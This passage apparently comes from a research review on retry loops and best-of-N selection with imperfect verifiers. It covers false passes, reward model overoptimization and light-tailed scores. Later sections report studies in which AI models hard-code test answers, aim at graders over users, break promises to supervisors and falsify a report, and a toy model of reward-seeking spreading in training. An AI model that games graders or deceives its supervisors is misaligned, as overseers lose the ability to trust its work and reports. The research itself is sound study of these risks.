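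With a cost of 4, the best budget was at most 5 attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. At high enough costs, the best budget was zero, so a developer would do better not to use the model at all.

They also built a simple model of the process, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The check accepts a quarter of wrong programs. The model then gives the share of passes that are false as 16% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the developer should stop after one.

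The results differed considerably between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, false passes became much more common with more attempts. For the Code Llama and Command families they rose only gradually, so the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when false passes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues say they found no intuitive reason for this. More tasks may be moderately difficult for those models, which would make the easy tasks run out more slowly. Problems with weak tests may also leave the loop early, which would partly offset the effect. Both explanations are guesses, but they are reason enough not to treat five attempts as a general rule.

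GPT-4o gained little from retrying, whatever the penalty for a false pass, because it solved most HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The same is presumably true of today's much stronger models. For them, the ceiling matters on harder tasks, where p is low again and the tests may be no better.

False passes were also worse in ways that the tests didn't measure. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow conventions for naming, line length and comments, and false passes followed them less often than correct programs did. In one of the ten false passes they read closely, the program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

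### Evidence from mathematics

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how the frequency of false passes varies with the number of attempts a problem needs. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A solution passed if its final answer matched a reference answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a pass, and sampled 100 passing solutions from each group. Three people with PhDs in mathematics judged these solutions without knowing which group they came from. Two AI judges graded a sample of 1,000 per group.

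| Attempts needed | False passes, human reviewers | False passes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False passes, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. The AI judges found the same rise but at much lower rates, so they probably miss at least half of what the human reviewers catch.

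These percentages are high partly because Rao and colleagues count a solution with the right final answer as a false pass if its reasoning is unsound. Many of these solutions would satisfy a developer who needs only the answer. The first group also excludes the easiest problems, those on which both of the first two solutions passed, so 28% probably overstates how often a first-attempt pass is false.

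Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They checked the reasoning behind correct final answers from Google's Minerva 62B model. On the easiest of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels, fewer than 5% of these answers had faulty reasoning, but on the hardest level 30% did. They also looked at problems for which majority voting chose a wrong answer but only one of 256 samples had the right one. About 30% of those correct answers had faulty reasoning.

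The effect may be small on easier problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) graded 105 solutions with correct final answers to grade-school word problems and found that over 90% had sound reasoning. Even on problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and one was not. The other three belonged to a problem whose reference answer was wrong. Fifteen solutions are too few to rule out a moderate rise in false passes, though a rate near 49% looks unlikely for such problems.

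In another experiment, Rao and colleagues deliberately replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the problems, so the check would accept only wrong solutions on nearly all of them. With 2 attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution matching the false answer in 4.3% of cases. With 16 attempts, it did so in 28.1%, close to the 30% expected if each attempt had the same 2.2% chance of giving 0 as its answer. Rao and colleagues call this kind of sampling an "adversarial miner", but extra attempts alone are enough to produce the increase.

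Meir and colleagues show how the ceiling falls as a check gets worse. They took real answers from Llama 3.1 8B and simulated checks that wrongly accept or reject a fixed share of them. The table gives the share of problems for which the check accepted a correct answer. The budget averaged three attempts per problem for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and five for MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions.

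| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 97.3% | 83.5% |
| 8% | 15% | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 90.3% | 63.1% |

Results with the worst check are about 9 percentage points lower than with the perfect check on the easy benchmark and 24 points lower on the hard one, as the formula predicts. The true loss on MMLU-Pro is probably larger, since results with the perfect check were likely still improving when the budget ran out.

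If all the problems share one small budget of attempts, though, false passes can increase the number truly solved. Suppose a developer works through GSM8K in random order, retrying each problem until an answer passes, and stops after as many attempts as there are problems. This solves 34% of the problems with a perfect check and 68% with the check that accepts 25% of wrong answers, because false passes move the developer on from problems that would otherwise have used up the budget. A better way to avoid getting stuck is to give every unsolved problem one attempt per round, which solves 81% with a perfect check and the same number of attempts.

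### When the check makes no false passes

The ceiling disappears if ε is exactly zero. The formula then gives 100% for any task the generator can ever solve, though solving it may take many attempts. Proof checkers come close to this. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so a proof accepted after 10,000 attempts is as trustworthy as one accepted on the first. Stroebl and colleagues agree, and limit their argument to imperfect checks. However, a valid proof may still answer the wrong question if somebody translated the original question into formal language incorrectly.

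Brown and colleagues make the best case for allowing many attempts. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, and found that it often keeps rising up to 10,000 attempts. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found valid Lean proofs for more problems than GPT-4o did with one attempt each. The gain can be large for a weak model. On CodeContests, coverage for Google's small Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

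Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 software issues from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best system at the time resolved 43% with one attempt.

This result is weaker evidence against a ceiling than the Lean proofs are, because attempts counted as successes if they passed test suites. The 56% is therefore a score on those tests. The same tests selected and graded the changes, so the experiment couldn't have revealed any false passes among them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original tests for both purposes. Brown and colleagues themselves warn that unit tests are less thorough than proof checkers.

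Without an automatic check, most of the gains from making many attempts disappear. On MATH problems, Brown and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they had to choose one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because the methods often failed to pick out the correct answers.

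The two sides disagree less about small numbers of attempts. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, more than single attempts by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software framework, at less than a third of the cost. Five is also within the range that Stroebl and colleagues found best when false passes are harmful. The two sides disagree mainly about hundreds or thousands of attempts, where most new successes come from tasks with a very low p and even a tiny ε is enough to make those successes unreliable.

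### Asking the same check again

So far, every attempt has produced a new output. If the check is random, a wrong output can also pass because someone submits it again. Suppose an AI judge has a 5% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer each time it reads it, independently of earlier readings. The chance that at least one of 20 readings ends in a pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

After 50 readings, the chance of at least one pass is 92%. This is the retry loop with p = 0, since the output can't become correct and every pass it gets is false. This can happen if an automated system resubmits unchanged work after a rejection, or reruns a failed check in case the failure was a glitch.

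Test suites can have the same problem. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the model's solutions didn't sort the items, so they passed or failed by chance on each run.

For a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers on average, 64% is the worst case, because it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If the judge always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, the false-pass rate stays at 5% however many times it rereads them. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so much of the error depends on the answer rather than the particular reading.

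This also limits the obvious precaution, a majority vote over several readings. If every wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing, a vote of three readings cuts that to 0.7%. But suppose a third of wrong answers pass 70% of the time and the rest never do, while correct answers pass 95% of the time. If half of all answers are correct, 80% of those that pass a single reading are correct. That share falls to 79% with a vote of three and to 75% with a very large number of readings, because the vote turns a likely false pass into a certain one. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it increases false passes by a larger factor than correct ones. Real AI judges met this condition on the MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

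## What do the errors of real verifiers look like in the tail?

Researchers have measured the errors of reward models more closely than those of other verifiers. Reward model scores usually look light-tailed, yet the true quality of the highest-scoring attempt sometimes falls as the number of attempts allowed grows. This suggests that the errors depend on quality, though few experiments can distinguish that explanation from others.

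### A reward model standing in for the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to track true quality as selection got stronger, but collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for true quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used them as verifiers. As the number of attempts grew, the large model's score for the answer the verifier selected, which they call the gold reward, rose and then fell.

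For best-of-N, they found that the gold reward follows

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the winner's gain over an unselected output, and n is the number of attempts. KL is the divergence of the selected outputs from the generator's usual ones, so d measures how strongly the developer selects. The constant α is the gain per unit of d when d is near zero, and β sets how fast that rate falls as d grows. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

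The distance d grows slowly, from 1.18 with 10 draws to 2.43 with 1,000 and 3.16 with 60,000. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 draws, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The gain would fall to zero at about 24 million draws. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using budgets of up to 1,000 draws and tested it at up to 60,000, so the curve beyond 1,000 draws was a prediction.

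Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the verifier. More training data also helped, although verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the peak depends on the number of comparisons.

If quality and error were independent and normal, the winner's quality would keep rising roughly in proportion to d, and β would be zero. Gao and colleagues estimate the predictable discount by comparing α with the steeper slope of the verifier's own score, and β measures the harm beyond that discount. They conclude that either the error isn't normal and independent or some other Goodhart mechanism is at work, and their data don't show which.

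The gold reward also has errors. If the large model and the small ones all score confident answers too highly, the experiment counts that shared error as quality. The true decline could therefore be worse than the measured one.

### Two reward models with light-tailed scores

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with a normal distribution and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly the tail falls off.

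The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail while the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. The Llama texts are the better guide, since no developer runs best-of-N on random tokens. Zhang and colleagues also say that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

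These are measurements of the score U, not of the error X. A light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error if error and quality are independent, because huge errors would produce huge scores. If they are dependent, huge overestimates could occur only on extremely bad outputs, leaving the scores looking ordinary. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely.

The larger gap concerns whether a check's errors are independent of output quality. The two normal checks compared earlier had identical score distributions, but one selected good outputs and the other selected bad ones.

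Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are hard to reconcile with the older result from Gao and colleagues, who found a downturn. By Kwa and colleagues' theorems, light-tailed error that is independent of quality shouldn't produce one. They think dependence between error and quality explains it. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

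The tail of a score on its own arbitrary scale can't show whether best-of-N is safe, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. When they trained a generator on these scores with a KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. But the transformation doesn't change the order of the outputs, so best-of-N would pick the same winner with or without it.

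### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the calibration curve, which gives the average true quality at each rank of the score. Let u be an output's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average quality at that rank. The winner's expected quality is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

With one draw, the weight N u^(N−1) is the same at every rank. As N grows, the weight moves towards the highest ranks. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve can't change direction more often than the calibration curve does, so if the best-of-N curve turns down, the calibration curve must fall somewhere.

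Their main test uses public data with 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task. The responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini. The five tasks were mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), programming (MBPP+) and following instructions (IFEval). Pairing each task with 13 reward models gave 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with that of all 32.

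The top four were at least as accurate as the average in 59 combinations and less accurate in six, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average (percentage points) | Best budget | Loss from best budget to 32 draws (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
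| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Eurus-7B is the only verifier with a statistically supported rise and fall in accuracy. Its accuracy peaks at two draws and is 0.059 lower by 32 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.100). Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B lower accuracy from the second draw, so even a model with 340 billion parameters can do harm. The results for the other two verifiers could be chance, given how many combinations the experiment tested.

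This is the same Starling-7B whose scores looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks differ, but a developer reassured by those scores would have lost 16.5 points of accuracy on these programming problems.

The second column suggests that the defect is mostly visible outside the extreme tail. Four of the six reward models ranked the wrong program above the right one more often than not, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed it. Gui and colleagues found that low ranking accuracy was about as good as their tail measure at predicting where a lower budget would help. The spread of the scores' upper tail predicted this worse than chance. Their simulations had shown that a check can rank 83% of pairs correctly and still fail at the top, but none of these reward models clearly behaved that way. The one hint of it was that a seventh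 combination, on GPQA, also turned negative when they looked at only the top two responses instead of the top four.

The errors also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four responses were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did well with some generators and badly with others. A developer who changes the generator therefore can't rely on earlier measurements of the verifier's tail.

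The high-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, define the requested function, include a docstring and come with an explanation. A reward model that can't run code may be rewarding these features instead of correctness. That would fit the finding that all the failures were in programming, but Gui and colleagues didn't test the cause.

### A downturn on MATH-500 and its confound

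In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues used a larger pool of answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and 256 for each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without.

None of the eight combinations had a supported downturn when the reward models saw the question, but one did when they saw only the answer. Tulu-3 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 draws and was 6.0 points lower at 256 draws.

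Removing the question had also changed the format, because the answer now appeared as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. That result alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model becomes exploitable when it isn't given the question. Gui and colleagues ran a control that kept the normal format and replaced the question with a note saying it had been omitted. Tulu then peaked at 96 draws and lost only 0.8 points by 256, which could easily be chance. Pairing each answer with the wrong question didn't produce a clear downturn either.

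| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Best budget | Loss by 256 draws (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only, as a user message | 58% | 4 | 6.0 |
| Answer with question omitted | 70% | 96 | 0.8 |
| Answer with wrong question | 61% | 16 | 1.0 |

The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the change of format may be responsible. The result is a reason to be careful about using a reward model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but it is weak evidence about reward models in normal use.

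### Larger pools and smaller reward models

Yano and colleagues went much further into the tail. They had six recent reward models score the 10,000 outputs per problem that Brown and colleagues had released, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs from mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. Accuracy rose quickly with the budget under a perfect check, but with the reward models it often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

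Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In Yano and colleagues' model with normally distributed scores, this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall. They take the combination as evidence that such failures are common in practice.

That seems too strong, because variance reflects both ends of the distribution and only the upper end affects best-of-N. The pool includes Pythia-12B, a weak generator that presumably writes some gibberish. If a reward model gives the gibberish very low scores, the variance of wrong answers' scores rises, but no wrong answer becomes more likely to be selected. The falling accuracy curves are better evidence than the variances.

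The two studies agree about Skywork's Qwen3-4B model, the one reward model they clearly share. It was the main exception to the variance pattern, and in Gui and colleagues' MATH-500 experiment its accuracy was still highest at 256 draws. Elsewhere, Yano and colleagues found more failures on mathematics, possibly because they used budgets up to 40 times larger or because some of their generators were much weaker.

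In the first of two experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the reward model's score, except among the top scorers, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose. The selected response's true reward rose and then fell, as this setup guaranteed.

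In the second experiment, they followed the design of Gao and colleagues. They used an established reward model as the true reward and trained reward models with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each trained model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and in others selection reduced it from the start. The experiment confirms that downturns happen with learned errors, but because the trained models are tiny, it gives little evidence of how common downturns are with good verifiers.

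Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the winner's true reward can change direction at most once as the budget grows. The theorem needs a further condition, because the best-of-N curve can change direction as often as the calibration curve does. For example, the earlier check with a 5-point bonus for a quirk gives a curve that changes direction twice.

### AI judges and test suites

Recent measurements of AI judges mostly cover error rates rather than tails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites an AI judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. By the formula for retrying, if the generator solves a problem one time in ten, only 22% of the answers this judge accepts would be correct. The figure would be 77% for a stricter verifier the review cites, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of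 wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the wrong answers used to test AceMath-7B-RM were correct answers that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

The same review reports that when the "answer" was only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted it 6.0% of the time. The largest overestimates here go to outputs with no content, and this pattern makes selection harmful. A generator attempting the problem will rarely write such an answer, so these errors may not matter at small budgets.

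Repeated grading removes little of a judge's error. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that averaging 16 gradings raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%, because the errors on harder examples are correlated. If 15 gradings were independent and each was right 74.7% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Different judges also share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges together carry about as much information as two independent ones.

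Coarse scores make the tail simpler because the top grade acts as a cap. Iyengar proves that the winner's accuracy approaches the accuracy of all outputs with that grade. A test suite is the extreme case, with only two grades, so its calibration curve is flat at the top, at a height equal to the share of passing programs that are correct. Studying the tail of a test suite therefore only requires the false-pass rates discussed earlier, which are much easier to measure.

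The measurement still has to be made within each task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar examined a verifier that gives each proposed fix a graded score. It scored a correct fix above a wrong one 79% of the time when comparing fixes across all issues, but only 75% of the time when comparing fixes for the same issue. The verifier gave higher scores on easier issues, which makes it look more accurate across the whole set but doesn't help a developer choose between two fixes for one issue.

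### Why tails resist measurement

The winner of N draws comes from the top 1/N of scores about 63% of the time. A developer who selects from 10,000 draws therefore needs to know how good the top-scoring 0.01% of outputs are, but a pool of 256 outputs will usually contain none of them.

Gui and colleagues put a number on this. If two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, and quality runs from 0 to 1, the winner's expected quality can differ between them by at most

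1 − (1 − δ)^N.

Suppose two verifiers behave identically except in the top 0.01% of scores, where every output is correct under one and wrong under the other. With 256 draws, the accuracy of the selected outputs differs by 2.5 percentage points, about as large as the error margins in the MATH-500 experiment. With 10,000 draws, it differs by 63 points.

Using more problems doesn't solve this. The MATH-500 pool contains 128,000 answers, so about 13 of them should be in the top 0.01% for their own problem. But nobody can tell which ones, because the highest-scoring of 256 answers to a problem might rank in the top 0.01% of everything the generator could write, or only in the top 1%.

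The alternative is to fit a curve to the observed scores and extend it into the tail. But this assumes the shape of the tail, which is what we are trying to find out, since 256 outputs would rarely reveal a rare heavy-tailed component like the one described earlier.

### What data would decide between the accounts

The most direct test is to run best-of-N at the full budget and grade the winners. To measure the accuracy of the best of 10,000 outputs to within 5 percentage points, a developer would need about 400 tasks and 4 million outputs. The verifier has to score every output, but only the 400 winners need careful grading.

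To learn why accuracy changes, the developer would also grade lower-ranked outputs and track how the odds of being correct change as the score rises. For outputs that are either right or wrong, the accounts predict different patterns.

| Odds of being correct near the top of the scores | Account that fits |
|---|---|
| Keep rising | Predictable discount |
| Fall back to the odds for an unselected output | Heavy-tailed error, independent of quality |
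| Fall below the odds for an unselected output | Errors that favour bad outputs |
| Stay constant among all outputs that pass | Ceiling set by false passes |

If the odds level off above those for an unselected output, that would fit exponential error, which the first account also covers. The second and third patterns can look alike for a while, because odds that are falling towards the average may later fall below it.

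Comparing the scores of correct and wrong outputs would help to show whether the error depends on quality. If it doesn't, the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with the correct group's shifted upwards by a fixed amount. If the wrong group has a longer upper tail, the error depends on quality. Gui and colleagues also suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong outputs that score above each level. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail bends downwards, and a heavy tail flattens out. They couldn't do this with their public data because 32 responses per prompt were too few.

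Yano and colleagues scored a pool large enough for such plots. It has 10,000 outputs per problem, so the top 0.1% contains 10 for each. Averaged over many problems, that should be enough to describe budgets of about 1,000 outputs.

The grading also has to be independent of the verifier. Rao and colleagues found that AI judges reported far fewer false passes than human experts did, so a study that used another AI judge as ground truth could miss many of the verifier's errors. Formal proofs, much more thorough hidden tests and human experts are safer standards, but proofs and such tests exist only for some kinds of task, and experts are expensive.

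## Does check-gaming require a system that aims at the check?

Suppose a program answers 20 true-or-false questions by flipping a virtual coin. A developer runs it 1,000 times and keeps the answer sheet with the highest mark, which will typically have 17 correct answers. That sheet looks as if the program had seen the answer key, but on 20 new questions the program will average 10 correct answers, because it is still guessing.

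An output games a check if it passes or scores well through the check's mistakes and not through its quality. The coin example suggests that this doesn't require anything to aim at the check. The same argument applies to an AI model if its weights stay fixed and each attempt starts afresh. Let Q(y) be the probability that the generator writes output y, and let A(y) be the probability that the check accepts it. If the developer retries until something passes, the loop returns y with probability

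P(y) = Q(y) · A(y) / Σ Q(z) · A(z),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs z. Replacing the test suite changes A but not Q. The generator would have written each output just as often if the suite had never existed, so only the selection step can explain why the returned outputs fit the suite's gaps.

This argument shows that gaming can occur without aim, but not that any particular model lacks aim. It assumes that Q doesn't depend on the check. Q may depend on the check, even with fixed weights and independent draws, if the prompt describes the tests or if earlier training rewarded the model for passing similar ones.

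### What false passes in code look like

Many false passes look like mistakes that a programmer could make without knowing anything about the tests. Stroebl and colleagues examined one that rounded numbers down unnecessarily, which the tests missed because they used only whole numbers. Similarly, a function that computes an average may divide by zero when the list is empty, and tests that never try an empty list won't catch the error.

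The rounding error is good evidence that the generator wasn't aiming at the tests. A correct program would also have passed, so a generator trying to satisfy the tests had no reason to add the rounding. Stroebl and colleagues write that weaker models tend to produce fragile solutions that "exploit the limitations of the unit tests", but "exploit" here describes the result, not a purpose.

Their comparison between models also suggests that check-gaming doesn't require aiming at the check. Aiming presumably takes some skill, yet the weaker models had the larger share of false passes. Iyengar found that wrong programs pass more often when they come from more capable models, which is harder to interpret. Those models may make subtler mistakes or be better at guessing what the tests cover.

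### The evidence that models learn to aim at the grader

The opposing case starts from reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hard-coding expected test answers into a program or playing down problems with their work. Hard-coded answers are hard to explain as an ordinary mistake.

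Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI looked for the motive behind such behaviour. Two papers by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the longer *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

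However, written reasoning is an incomplete guide. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions targeted at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some transcripts, the models targeted the grader without stating any reasoning about graders.

Højmark and colleagues instead tested whether a model behaves differently when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the grader's preference as fact, because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated only in the prompt, or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't simply imitate a described behaviour.

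Changing one belief wasn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The experiment therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

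gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties also included OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union law, which served as a control because it should have little effect on a coding model.

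They applied this to four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at successive stages of an o3 run that trained capabilities without any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed less, so the later model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises.

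Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
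|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the dishonesty didn't come from learning that the grader rewards completion. Most of it disappeared when the model learned that the grader rewards honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the model a reason to falsify a regulatory report.

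To test whether the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations its results suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method also responded strongly to a version of the model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the corresponding gaps were 2 and 15 points.

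Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have this effect on every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a forum post by vigji, describes repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all models trained this way are reward-seekers.

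Reward-seeking is also different from check-gaming. A reward-seeker facing a check without mistakes would just do good work, and using the style of quotation marks that a grader scores higher harms nobody. Conversely, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may have learned to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without ever reasoning about reward. Their results show that some models act on beliefs about a grader, but not how many of the false passes in an ordinary retry loop come from such models.

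### Why reward-seeking might spread during training

Nobody has to intend reward-seeking for it to become common, because reinforcement learning is itself a selection process. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, sets out a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The model resembles replicator dynamics, a standard description of evolution. In replicator dynamics, the share p of attempts with a trait changes at a rate proportional to

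p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without the trait. Suppose 1% of attempts begin as reward-seeking and they earn 0.2 more reward than the rest. If that advantage lasted, the share would reach half after about 23 units of training time. But ordinary problem-solving improves too. If it catches up after 10 units, the advantage disappears and the share stops at about 7%.

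Training on varied tasks can change the outcome, because thinking about what a grader wants may help on many kinds of tasks, while a trick for sorting lists helps on few. Suppose the model trains on five kinds of tasks at once, and an increase in reward-seeking on one carries over at half strength to each of the other four. Reward-seeking then spreads three times as fast. If ordinary skills don't carry over and still take 10 units to catch up, the share reaches about 80%.

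In simulations for *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could come to dominate even from a very low starting share if training was varied enough. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that attempts divide strictly into reward-seeking and others, and that skill learned in one kind doesn't carry over to the other. One commenter objects that reasoning about reward takes effort, so it may not be worthwhile if the model needs the ordinary skill anyway.

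*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) generalises this reasoning into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is a stronger prediction than the toy model's, because in the toy model each added environment also speeds up learning. The prediction would also explain why a model might learn to aim at graders in general and not just at one faulty test suite.

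### Selection amplifies deliberate gaming too

The selection formula doesn't depend on why the generator wrote an output. Suppose a model solves a hard task correctly in 1% of attempts, deliberately games the tests in another 1%, and fails in the rest, so half of the passing outputs are gamed. If the developer allows 100 attempts, the loop returns a gamed output 43% of the time, compared with 1% for a single attempt. These figures would be the same if the gamed outputs were accidents.

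If the model's goals differ from the developer's, its gaming is an example of the adversarial mechanism, and selection makes gamed outputs more common. A developer who reads 50 single outputs and finds no deliberate gaming has therefore learned little about what a long search will return. If 1% of outputs are gamed, a sample of 50 will contain no gamed outputs 61% of the time.

### Feeding failure messages into the next attempt

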